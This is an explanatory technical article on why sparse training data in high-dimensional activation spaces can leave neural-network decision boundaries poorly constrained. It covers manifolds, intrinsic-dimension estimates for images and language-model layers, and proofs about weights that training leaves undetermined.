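# Sparse training data in high-dimensional activation spaces and poorly constrained decision boundaries

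## Activation spaces, data manifolds and decision boundaries

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, uses its weights to compute a new list, and passes that list to the next layer. The last layer produces an answer, such as the name of the object in a photograph or a prediction of the next word in a text. During training, a computer adjusts the weights in small steps until the answers are close to the right ones on a large collection of examples. People then use the network on inputs outside that collection, where it often works well but sometimes fails in ways that surprise its developers.

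One explanation for those failures is geometric. Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of *n* numbers, which can be treated as a point in *n*-dimensional space. In modern networks this space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the training examples take up very little of it. Training checks the network's answers only at those examples. Many boundaries between one answer and another would do equally well in training but differ elsewhere in the space, and the network may learn a bad one.

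### From an input to a point

Take a layer with two inputs and three neurons, the units that each compute one number of the layer's output. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. (Engineers call this last step a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.) Let the inputs be *p* and *q*, and let the neurons compute

a₁ = max(0, p − q)
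a₂ = max(0, p + q − 1)
a₃ = max(0, q − p)

The input (2, 1) gives (1, 2, 0). This list is the layer's activation for that input. It is a point in the layer's activation space, the three-dimensional space of all possible lists, with one axis per neuron. If the space is pictured as a room with a₂ as the height, inputs with *p* greater than *q* land on one wall, where a₃ is zero, and inputs with *q* greater than *p* land on the adjoining wall, where a₁ is zero. No input lands between the walls, because a₁ and a₃ can never both be positive. The next layer would still compute an answer for a point placed there.

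Language models do the same thing on a larger scale. Nearly all of them are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry one long vector per token from layer to layer. Each layer takes this vector, called the residual stream, as input and adds its own result to it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a vector of 4,096 entries. After every layer, each token is therefore a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the point after the last layer determines the probabilities of about 128,000 possible next tokens. The model is old by the field's standards, but researchers still run experiments on its family because anyone can download and inspect the weights.

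### Manifolds and boundaries

A dot on a curve drawn on paper has two coordinates, but anyone who knows the curve can locate the dot with one number, its distance along the curve. The paper's two dimensions are the ambient dimension, and the curve's one dimension is the intrinsic dimension. The difference between them is the codimension, which counts the independent directions that lead off the curve. In this case it is one. A bedsheet hanging in a room has ambient dimension three, intrinsic dimension two and codimension one, while a thread in the same room has codimension two. Crumpling the sheet or tangling the thread changes none of these numbers.

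A manifold extends smooth curves and surfaces to any number of dimensions. On a manifold of intrinsic dimension *k*, every small patch looks like ordinary flat space with *k* coordinates. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) gives essentially this definition and notes that a dataset's ambient dimension is known, but its intrinsic dimension has to be estimated from the sample.

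The data manifold is the set on or near which real data lie. The manifold hypothesis is the belief that this set has far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and its best examples come from physics. If someone photographs one object many times while moving the lamp and the camera, each picture may consist of a million numbers, but the positions of the lamp and the camera determine all of them. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) includes such pictures and the sounds of speech among its examples, and attributes their low dimension to constraints from physical law. Text has no similarly clear physical constraints, so for the activations of a language model the hypothesis rests much more on measurement.

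A decision boundary is the surface on which a classifier switches from one answer to another. It has one dimension fewer than the space, so it is a line on paper and a surface in a room. Suppose the dots on the left half of the curve belong to class A and those on the right half to class B. Any line that crosses the curve once, between the last A and the first B, classifies every dot correctly. The dots roughly determine where the line crosses the curve, but not its angle. In the room, the boundary is a partition that cuts the hanging sheet along a seam, and it can swing about that seam without misclassifying any dots. If the sheet is crumpled, the swinging partition eventually hits another fold, so curved data restrict the boundary more than flat data do. Each additional dimension off the manifold adds another direction in which the boundary can tilt. A 20-dimensional manifold in a 4,096-dimensional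 space leaves 4,076 such directions.

### What the training loss measures

Training needs a number to reduce, the training loss. For *N* examples, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, and a network *f*, it is

L = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

where ℓ measures how far one answer is from the correct one. For a language model, xᵢ is a stretch of text, yᵢ is the token that in fact came next, and ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to that token. The sum runs over the training examples and contains no term for any other input. Its influence elsewhere is indirect: the same weights serve all inputs, so adjusting them for one example changes the answers for others.

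The three-neuron layer shows how little this can settle. Add a final layer that computes the score s = a₁ − a₂ + c·a₃ and answers A when the score is positive and B when it is negative. Suppose that every training example has *p* greater than *q*. The input (2, 0) then gives a score of 1 and the answer A, while (2, 1) gives −1 and the answer B. Both have a₃ = 0, and so does every other training example, which means that the weight *c* always multiplies zero. Every value of *c* produces exactly the same loss. Now someone enters (1, 2), whose activation is (0, 2, 1). The score is c − 2, so the answer is B if *c* happens to be 0 and A if it happens to be 5. Geometrically, *c* is the angle of the door: each value gives a different plane through the same seam on the first wall. (Plain gradient descent, the usual training method, would leave *c* at its random starting value.)

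A region of the space is poorly constrained when many different boundaries in it would give the same training loss, so something other than that loss must determine which one the network learns. *Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021) describes learning as a search for the most regular function among all those that pass through the training points, and uses the standard term "inductive bias" for whatever defines "regular". This bias may come from the network's architecture, an explicit penalty on large weights, or the training procedure itself.

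So a poorly constrained boundary can still be predictable. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), ReLU networks with one hidden layer learn x² from points between −3 and 3. Such a network computes a series of connected straight segments, and the outermost segment continues indefinitely beyond the training range. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so a network that continues at about that slope returns roughly 50 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. The extrapolation is a straight line because of the architecture, not the data.

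### Gaps along the manifold and gaps off it

The places without data are of two kinds, and the difference matters for what more data can do. Some lie on the manifold, between one dot on the curve and the next. A larger sample from the same source shrinks these gaps, at a rate that depends on the intrinsic dimension. Others lie off the manifold, in the blank paper on either side of the curve. A thousand more dots from the same source do nothing for the blank paper, since they all land on the curve again. (Real data carry some noise, so the line has a little thickness.)

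*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) compares how many balls it takes to cover a manifold with how many it takes to cover a tube around it. The tube contains every point within a fixed distance of the manifold, and the balls have that distance as their radius. The tube has as many dimensions as the whole space, even when the manifold has far fewer. For a flat square sheet ten units on a side and a radius of one, the paper's formulas give about 50 balls for the sheet, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space, and at least 65,000 for the tube in 4,096 dimensions. Balls centered on the 50 points that cover the sheet fill less than 0.1% of that tube. For a manifold of *k* dimensions in a space of *d*, the lower bound for the tube grows like (d − k) to the power k/2, so the gap is larger for manifolds with more dimensions than a sheet.

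These figures apply to a learner that is guaranteed to be correct only inside the balls. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new point the label of the closest training point, classifies the whole tube correctly if the training points sample the manifold densely enough. The region it assigns to each training point extends away from the manifold, so it labels the empty space in the tube correctly without any data there. High codimension therefore makes errors possible, but whether they occur depends heavily on the learning method.

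### Counting cells

Counting cells gives a rough sense of the size of the gaps along the manifold. Dividing each axis of a space into ten intervals gives a line 10 cells, a square 100, a cube 1,000, and a *k*-dimensional space 10ᵏ. The Llama Team trained their models on about 15 trillion tokens. Even if each token landed in its own cell, the tokens would fill only about 15% of the cells in a 14-dimensional space.

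| Dimensions | Cells | Largest share that 15 trillion points can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | all |
| 13 | 10 trillion | all |
| 14 | 100 trillion | 15 percent |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | about 1 in 7 million |
| 4,096 | 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ | about 1 in 10⁴⁰⁸³ |

There are enough tokens to fill every cell in 13 dimensions, but not in 14. Twenty dimensions is still a modest number. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that natural photographs of a single class of object occupy about that many. Larger collections of text don't help much. Qwen3-8B, a later model whose vector also has 4,096 entries, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, according to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). That many tokens could reach at most about one in three million of the cells in 20 dimensions, and still could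 not fill the cells in 14. The true shares must be smaller, because language repeats itself and many tokens fall into the same cells.

A network can be right even in cells that contain no training data, because a sufficiently regular function can be learned without a data point in every cell. For example, if the right answer is a linear function of 20 coordinates, 21 well-placed points determine it everywhere.

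Smoothness in the everyday sense, where a small change in input causes only a small change in output, is too weak to make a function learnable from few observations in high dimensions. Bronstein and colleagues show this with a function that has a small bump in each of the 2ᵈ quadrants of a *d*-dimensional space, pointing up or down at random. The function is smooth, but predicting which way a bump points requires an observation in its quadrant, so the number of observations needed still grows exponentially with the dimension. Requiring the function to have many well-behaved derivatives helps only if their number grows in proportion to the dimension, which Bronstein and colleagues regard as unrealistic.

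Structure in a function can reduce the number of examples needed to learn it. Suppose that a function of 20 variables is a sum of ten functions of two variables each. With ten intervals per axis, each part has 100 cells, so about a thousand values describe the whole function, instead of 10²⁰. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) analyzes functions built up from simpler ones. In its analysis, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the component functions, not with that of the whole space. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, studied data generated by simple grammars, with large features assembled from smaller ones, and found that the number of examples a generative model needs grows only polynomially with the dimension of the data. Both analyses assume the structure at the outset. Networks' ability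 to learn language suggests that language has a lot of structure, since 15 trillion examples would be far too few to learn a structureless function of even 20 variables. The cell count is best read as a measure of how much information must come from somewhere other than the data.

### Input space and hidden activation space

So far, "space" has referred to both input space and activation space. In input space, the coordinates are the raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel, so the data points stay fixed during training. In a hidden layer's activation space, each point's position depends on the weights of the earlier layers, so the points move as training changes those weights.

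The cloud of points changes shape during training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses two measures of how widely the last layer's activations spread over the available directions. In the OLMo2 and Pythia families of models, these measures pass through three distinct phases while the loss falls almost steadily. Such changes count partly against the theory and partly for it. Training can move the points of different classes apart, which leaves ample room for a boundary between them. But a later layer also has to follow points that keep moving, and it may have been accurate early in training in regions that the points have since left.

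Hidden points also differ from raw inputs in that some input has to produce them. Any setting of the pixels gives a valid picture, even if a meaningless one, but not every hidden activation can be reached by choosing an input. In the three-neuron layer above, for example, no input produces a point in the space between the two walls. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, with probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts lead to different activations at the last token, both before training and after any finite amount of it. They also found no two prompts with the same activation in billions of comparisons across six models. The proof requires smooth neurons, so it doesn't cover the ReLU layer above, where the inputs (0, 0) and (−1, −1) both give (0, 0, 0). Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) build on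 this result in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. Prompts are strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues call everything else a hole. They prove that adding a fixed vector to the activations, a common way of altering a model's behaviour, almost surely moves them into a hole.

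A hole in this sense may still lie extremely close to a real activation, since the theorem rules out only an exact match. The possible prompts are countable, but that does not make the reachable points scarce. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the possible prompts of a little over 800 tokens outnumber the 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ cells of the ten-interval grid. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, and where their activations land has to be tested by experiment. An activation can end up far from the training data because an unusual input carries it there or because an experimenter writes the numbers into the network directly. Only the first can happen to a model that its users reach through text alone.

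### The claim and what would count against it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network answer wrongly. Researchers usually limit the size of the change. Salvatore and colleagues, for instance, allow each pixel value to change by at most 8/255 of its range.

The claim to test is that training data occupy a thin, low-dimensional part of a network's activation space and so constrain the decision boundary poorly elsewhere, which causes errors there. Adversarial examples are the best-known errors this claim is meant to explain.

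The claim that sparse training data leave decision boundaries poorly constrained could fail in several ways. Measurements might show that the data spread over most of the available dimensions, which would leave little space off the manifold. Or networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data might classify points far from those data in the same way. The architecture and training procedure would then constrain the boundary where the data do not, and the question would be whether that shared boundary is a good one.

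The errors might also have a different cause. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) recounts the dispute over adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues placed them in improbable regions where data are rare, Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the near-linear behaviour of networks, and Tanay and Griffin attributed them to boundaries that tilt close to the data. The explanation from Ilyas and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the geometric claim. They argue that images contain faint patterns that predict the correct label but that people do not use, and that an attacker only has to alter those patterns. If a boundary follows these patterns, the data constrain it very well.

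In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) fed artificial activations into the middle of Llama 3.1 8B and other models. The later layers gradually moved these activations towards regions where real activations lie. If this holds widely, the later layers partly constrain the model's behaviour in much of the space around the data, even where no training example fell. That would not by itself make the model's answers right. The researchers also pushed the activation at a single token into the region associated with refusal, and the model then refused a harmless request.

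## Measurements of how many dimensions data and activations occupy

The geometric explanation requires data to leave most dimensions of their space unused. Researchers have estimated how many dimensions images and activations occupy, but their estimates for a single dataset can differ by a factor of ten. Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities.

### Variance along straight directions

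Principal component analysis finds flat structure in data. Its first component is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until there is one per coordinate. The variance along a component is the average squared distance from the mean, measured in that direction. These variances, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, are the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix. The usual summary is the smallest number of components that together reach a chosen share of the total variance.

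CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so it is a point in 3,072 dimensions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 98 components hold 90% of the dataset's variance and 216 hold 95%. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the corresponding counts were 86 and 153. The threshold is arbitrary, and raising it from 90% to 95% more than doubles the count for CIFAR-10.

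The participation ratio avoids a threshold. It is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give a participation ratio of 36/18 = 2. If *n* eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is *n*. However, large eigenvalues dominate the ratio. With one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1, it is 40,000/10,100, or about 4, although it takes 91 components to reach 95% of the variance. Someone who reports only one of these measures could therefore call the same data either four-dimensional or 91-dimensional.

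### Distances between neighbours

A curved sheet looks flat from close up, so another family of methods uses only the distances between neighbouring points. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced the two-nearest-neighbour estimator, or TwoNN. For each data point, it computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ is the distance to the nearest other point and r₂ is the distance to the second nearest.

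Suppose that the points scatter evenly over a small patch of dimension *d*. Once r₂ is known, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. Shrinking the radius of that ball by a factor μ leaves μ⁻ᵈ of its volume, so

P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ⁻ᵈ

On a line, half of all ratios exceed 2. On a plane half exceed 1.41, and in 20 dimensions half exceed only 1.035. In high dimensions, then, a point's neighbours are all at nearly the same distance. The logarithm of the ratio has an average of 1/*d*, so *N* points give the estimate

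d ≈ N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N)

Ratios of 1.2, 1.5 and 2 would give an estimated dimension of 3/1.28, or about 2.3. The density of the points cancels out if it hardly changes between a point and its second-nearest neighbour.

Facco and colleagues used a variant that fits a straight line to the logarithms. On 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, it estimated 2.01 dimensions. It was less accurate on a 20-dimensional dataset with many outliers, where it gave 6.05, then 22.16 after they excluded the 10% of points with the largest ratios. An older maximum-likelihood estimator applies the same reasoning to *k* neighbours instead of two.

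### Natural images

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied the maximum-likelihood estimator to seven image datasets. The estimate for CIFAR-10 rose from 13 with three neighbours to 26 with twenty. For ImageNet, which has 150,528 numbers per image, it rose from 26 to 43. To test the method on realistic images, they took an image generator with 128 input numbers and fixed all but ten of them at zero. These images can have at most ten dimensions, and the estimates settled near ten. This result supports the method at about ten dimensions, but a method that passes this test can still underestimate the dimension of data with a hundred.

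They also used generated pictures of two dog breeds to test which dimension matters for learning. Networks needed more training examples when the pictures had a higher intrinsic dimension. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side, with the intrinsic dimension fixed, made almost no difference, even though the larger pictures have hundreds of times as many directions off the manifold. The test pictures came from the same generator as the training pictures, so the experiment measured errors only on the manifold. A boundary that tilts badly just off the manifold would have scored equally well, so the result is not evidence against the geometric claim.

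### Curvature, noise and scarce data

Curvature explains much of the gap between 216 and roughly 20. For example, when a white dot moves along a row of 32 black pixels, one number describes its position. But each position lights up a different pixel, so the pictures extend along 31 perpendicular directions. Many ordinary changes in a photograph, such as a shift or a rotation, trace similar curved paths.

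Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, built an extreme case, the curve (sin t, sin 2t, …, sin 100t) in 100 dimensions. If *t* is spread evenly over a full circle, the 100 coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so the participation ratio is 100, although the curve is one-dimensional. The linear method that Stanczuk and colleagues tried gave an estimate of 98.

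Their own method gave the correct answer, 1. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. Close to the manifold, the model's correction for a noisy point is perpendicular to the manifold and points back toward it. They scattered noisy points around one real point, collected the corrections and counted the independent directions among them. That count is the codimension, and subtracting it from the dimension of the full space gives the intrinsic dimension. For spheres of 10 and 50 dimensions in a 100-dimensional space, the method gave 11 and 51.

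Noise raises the neighbour estimates, which is the opposite of what curvature does. Facco and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 points from a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. The estimate was 2 with about a thousand points, but it rose with more points because neighbours were then close enough together for the noise to matter. Both values are reasonable, since the dimension of a noisy plane depends on the scale at which it is measured. They recommend looking for a range of scales over which the estimate stays constant, and call that constant value the number of "soft" directions.

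Neighbour-based estimates of dimension are usually too low when data are scarce. In a *d*-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the typical spacing between *N* evenly scattered points is about N^(−1/d). For 50,000 points that is 0.004 in two dimensions, 0.58 in 20 and 0.90 in 100. At the larger spacings, a point's neighbourhood extends past the edge of the data, so the number of points within distance *r* grows more slowly than rᵈ and the estimator returns too low a dimension. Halving the spacing requires 2ᵈ times as many points, which is about a million times as many in 20 dimensions and 10³⁰ times as many in 100. Researchers therefore usually treat neighbour estimates as lower bounds, though noise can push them above the true dimension.

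The dimension of flat data is much easier to measure. According to *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data* (2019), principal component analysis needs only about *d* log *d* samples for *d* dimensions, or a few hundred for 100 dimensions.

Estimates of MNIST's intrinsic dimension show how large the shortfall may be. Pope and colleagues estimated 7 to 13 dimensions. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) used diffusion models and got 97, and *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites figures of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9.

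| Dataset | Numbers per image | Components for 95% of variance | Neighbour estimates | Diffusion estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 153 | 7–13 | 97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 216 | 13–26 | – |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | – | 26–43 | – |

The higher figures have problems of their own. Shrinking the digits to 12 by 12 pixels lowered the diffusion estimate from 97 to about 30, although people can still read digits of that size. Many of the 97 directions are probably fine details along the edges of the strokes. Even 152 dimensions, however, would leave 632 of the 784 directions off the manifold. (None of these numbers describes the region that a trained classifier assigns to a class, which can be far larger than the region its training images occupy.)

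### Layers of language models

For language models, the neighbour estimates are again small compared with the width, which is the number of entries in each token's vector. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ran passages from Wikipedia through six older models with widths of 768 to 2,048 and recorded about 1,800 activations per layer. The TwoNN estimates peaked between 19.2 and 22.1, or 1% to 3% of the width, and the maximum-likelihood estimates peaked between 23 and 30.

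These peaks hardly change even though the widths nearly triple. Mabrok treats this as a sign of common structure, but the equal sample sizes may be part of the reason. At a true dimension of 20, 1,800 points are typically spaced about 0.69 of the cloud's width apart, so a considerably higher true dimension could easily have gone unnoticed.

In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) studied 28 models with widths of 768 to 4,096. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and used three neighbour-based estimators to measure how many dimensions the activations occupy at the last token, where the model produces its answer. Most estimates fell between 5 and 37.

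In both studies, the estimated dimension rose over the early layers and fell towards the end. In Mabrok's six models, the maximum-likelihood estimate dropped to between 11 and 17 by the last layer. Joshi and colleagues found that the pattern was clearest in the output of the feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes every token separately, and more gradual in the residual stream. They also translated each layer's activations directly into an answer. On several tasks, the accuracy of these early answers jumped just after the peak in dimension, a link they describe as a correlation. One interpretation is that a model first gathers information from the context and then discards whatever doesn't affect the answer.

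### A theorem against the rise

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that these curves cannot show the intrinsic dimension. Nearly every component of a neural network is a Lipschitz function, so the distance between two outputs is never more than a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. Such a function can bend, squash or fold a sheet but cannot turn it into a solid block. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the dimension therefore never increases from one layer to the next. The estimates do increase, so they must be measuring something else. A constant downward bias would not explain the increase, because it would lower every estimate by the same amount.

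They then looked for what the estimates do track, using 10,000 prompts and three models with a width of 4,096. Over the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. If distances of 1 and 1.2 both grow by 2, their ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.07, and the dimension TwoNN infers from it nearly triples. Across layers, the estimates closely followed the entropy of the eigenvalues, which, like the participation ratio, is high when the variance spreads evenly over many directions. The estimates are meant to be nonlinear and local, but when used to compare layers they behave much like a linear, global measure.

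Schulte and Rügamer also point out that the isolated activations that prompts produce strictly have dimension zero. This is correct, but the strict definition has little to do with decision boundaries because it describes a set at vanishingly small distances. A network learns from a finite sample, and its boundary depends on whether there are training points within some ordinary distance in a given direction. For example, a sheet crumpled into a tight ball is strictly two-dimensional, but it leaves little empty space inside the ball. Estimates made at finite distances are therefore more relevant to the geometric claim, although they shouldn't be called the dimension of a manifold.

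### The sample behind the number

Finite-distance estimates depend heavily on which activations are sampled. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B. Nouns appeared to have the higher dimension in nearly every layer, but the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 occurrences of each word, prepositions had the higher estimated dimension.

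They traced the reversal to which neighbours the estimator compares. Activations for the same word in different contexts tend to cluster together. Suppose a sample has 10,000 activations, 100 for each of 100 nouns. If the estimator compares each point's 32nd and 64th neighbours, both can belong to the same noun as the point itself, so the result mostly describes how context changes that noun's activation. If it compares the 128th and 256th neighbours, both must belong to other nouns, so the result describes how the nouns lie relative to one another. The switch begins when the farther neighbour's rank equals the number of samples per word, and this held at all six scales they tried.

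The choice of sample can even reverse the direction of an effect. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) measured the cloud formed by the 1,024 tokens of a single prompt and found that shuffling the tokens raised its peak dimension. Cheng and colleagues had earlier collected the last token from each of many prompts and found that shuffling lowered the dimension. In *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, Janapati and Ji (2024) found that adding worked examples to the prompt changed the estimates for the same model and task.

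All this makes it hard to trust a difference between 15 and 25 dimensions, or an explanation that depends on which layer has the peak. It casts much less doubt on the gap between a few dozen dimensions and a few thousand.

### Token embeddings

Another objection is to the word "manifold" itself. A language model first converts each token to a vector, called its embedding, by looking it up in a table. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether these vectors could lie on one smooth surface. They counted the other tokens within a distance *r* of a given token. On a smooth surface of dimension *d*, the count grows like rᵈ, so a plot of its logarithm against the logarithm of *r* is a straight line with slope *d*. A significant bend in the line is evidence that the embeddings do not form a manifold at that token.

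Robinson and colleagues tested four models with vocabularies of about 32,000 to 50,000 tokens, and between 33 and 68 tokens failed in each. That is roughly one token in a thousand, but a single genuine failure rules out a smooth manifold of the kind assumed. The test assumes a limit on how sharply the manifold curves, and they acknowledge that a more strongly curved one could still fit. They also predict, but did not test, that prompts containing the tokens that failed produce less stable answers.

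The estimated dimensions are stronger evidence against a connected manifold than the failures are, because a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. At small distances in Mistral 7B, a quarter of the tokens had a local dimension of 9 or less and a quarter had 220 or more. In GPT-2, whose width is 768, the median was 14 at larger distances but 389 at small ones. That is about half of the available dimensions, so the embeddings are far from low-dimensional at that scale. The pattern resembles the noisy plane of Facco and colleagues, where the estimated dimension was also higher at smaller distances.

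The result applies to the embedding table, before any layer has combined a token with its context. Mabrok argues that smooth structure emerges in later layers, citing low estimated curvature and agreement between two estimators. But the two estimators use almost the same information, so their agreement is weak support. Images may not form one manifold either. Schulte and Rügamer describe work by Brown and colleagues in which different classes of images appeared to occupy separate pieces with different dimensions.

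Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that a finite dataset has no intrinsic dimension, because a sufficiently winding curve can pass through all of its points. Intrinsic dimension can only be a property of the distribution the data came from, and estimating it requires assumptions about how sharply that distribution's support may bend.

### A thin region instead of a manifold

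Most of the geometric claim holds if nearly all the probability lies in a thin region, one much narrower in most directions than in a few. This is a weaker condition than requiring the data to lie on a manifold. The region can have several pieces, sharp corners and varying thickness.

CIFAR-10 occupies a region like this according to the linear measurements, in which 216 directions share 95% of the variance and the other 2,856 share 5%. On average, the cloud of images is therefore about 16 times narrower along a direction in the second group than along one in the first. A box with 216 sides of length 1 and 2,856 sides of length 1/16 fills about one part in 10³⁴³⁹ of a cube with sides of length 1. Accounting for curvature would make the occupied share smaller still. The argument from sparse data still holds under the new wording, since nearly all of the volume around the images contains no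 images.

Without an exact codimension, formulas that depend on it, such as the covering bound of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, no longer apply. Being "off-manifold" also becomes a matter of degree. A step of a given length may stay among the data in a direction where they spread widely but leave them in a direction where they spread little, so its length has to be compared with the width of the data in that direction.

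The training loss now also provides some information about the narrow directions. In the three-neuron layer, the weight *c* was free because a₃ was exactly zero in every training example. If a few examples had a slightly positive a₃, the loss would depend slightly on *c*, and gradient descent would move *c* slowly towards a better value. How far *c* moved would depend on how long training lasted and on any penalty on large weights.

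## Proofs about what training leaves undetermined

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, usually to check whether the network represents some property of its input, such as whether a statement is true. It gives the simplest count of how much the data leave open. A linear probe takes an activation *a* with *n* entries and computes the score

s = w · a + b = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

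It answers "true" if the score is positive and "false" if it is negative.

Suppose someone trains this probe on 500 labelled activations from a layer of width 4,096. The activations span at most 500 dimensions, which leaves at least 3,596 independent directions perpendicular to all of them. Let *u* be any combination of those directions. Then *u* · *a* = 0 for every training activation *a*, so the weights *w* and *w* + *u* give every training example the same score. They can still give different answers for a new activation that has a component along *u*. This probe therefore has at least 3,596 free numbers, compared with one in the three-neuron network, the weight *c*.

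With so many dimensions, the probe can also fit almost any labels. If the 500 activations are linearly independent, its weights can be set to produce any 500 scores, so it can reach perfect training accuracy even on random labels. Researchers therefore test probes on activations held out of training. But if activations from the same source vary mainly within a few hundred directions, the held-out ones have almost no component along the other 3,596, and a probe can pass the test with almost any weights along those directions.

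The training method usually determines the free weights. Gradient descent leaves them at zero if they start at zero, and a penalty on large weights pushes them towards zero. With these weights at zero, the boundary is parallel to the free directions, so moving an activation along one never changes the probe's score. This is a sensible default when the direction is irrelevant, but the score also stays the same when an unfamiliar kind of input moves the activation along that direction for a reason that matters.

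### Updates built from incoming activations

The same argument applies to any layer that multiplies its incoming activation *a* by a matrix of weights *W*. Let z = Wa be the result, and for training example *i* let δᵢⱼ be the rate at which the loss rises as the *j*-th entry of *z* rises. By the chain rule, one step of gradient descent with step size η changes the weights of neuron *j* by

Δwⱼ = −(η/N) Σᵢ δᵢⱼ aᵢ

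The labels and the later layers affect only the coefficients δᵢⱼ. The update itself is always a sum of multiples of the incoming activations. If a direction *u* is perpendicular to all of those activations, then u · Δwⱼ = 0 at every step, and the component of wⱼ along *u* ends training at its random starting value. (Two networks with different starting values could then disagree along *u*, which researchers can test.)

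In *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, He, Tsai and Ward (2022) analyze linear regression on data that lies in a flat subspace. Gradient descent finds the best weights for the coordinates within the subspace. Training never changes the weights for the other coordinates, so the learned function's slope off the subspace keeps its random initial value. The ideal slope there is zero, because the right answer in their setting depends only on the position within the subspace. They prove that in ReLU networks, too, the slope off the subspace is sensitive to the initial values of weights that training cannot change.

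The argument depends on the dimension of the activations' linear span, which can be much larger than their intrinsic dimension. Enough points on the one-dimensional sine curve of Stanczuk and colleagues span all 100 dimensions and leave no weight free. Sharing weights also makes them easier to constrain. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, and a filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights. Patches from a few photographs are enough to span all 27 dimensions.

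Hidden layers weaken the result further, because their incoming activations change during training. A component keeps its starting value only if it is perpendicular to every activation the layer received at any step, including the disordered early ones. The activations from the trillions of tokens a language model trains on almost certainly span all 4,096 dimensions of its residual stream. Adam, a common training method for language models, rescales each weight's update separately, so it can move weights outside the span. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which pulls the free components towards zero.

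### Directions with a little variance

In a large network, then, few directions are likely to be completely free, but many have very little variance. Take one coordinate *x* with mean zero and variance *v*, uncorrelated with the others, and let w* be its ideal weight. Under squared loss, its contribution to the loss is ½v(w − w*)², with gradient v(w − w*). A step of size η therefore multiplies the error w − w* by

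1 − ηv

The direction with the largest variance limits the step size η, because training becomes unstable if η exceeds 2 divided by that variance. If the largest variance and the step size are both 1, training removes the error along that direction in one step, but about 90% of the error along a direction with variance 0.0001 remains after 1,000 steps.

| Variance of the direction | Error left after 1,000 steps | Steps to halve the error |
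|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 693 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 6,931 |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 693,147 |

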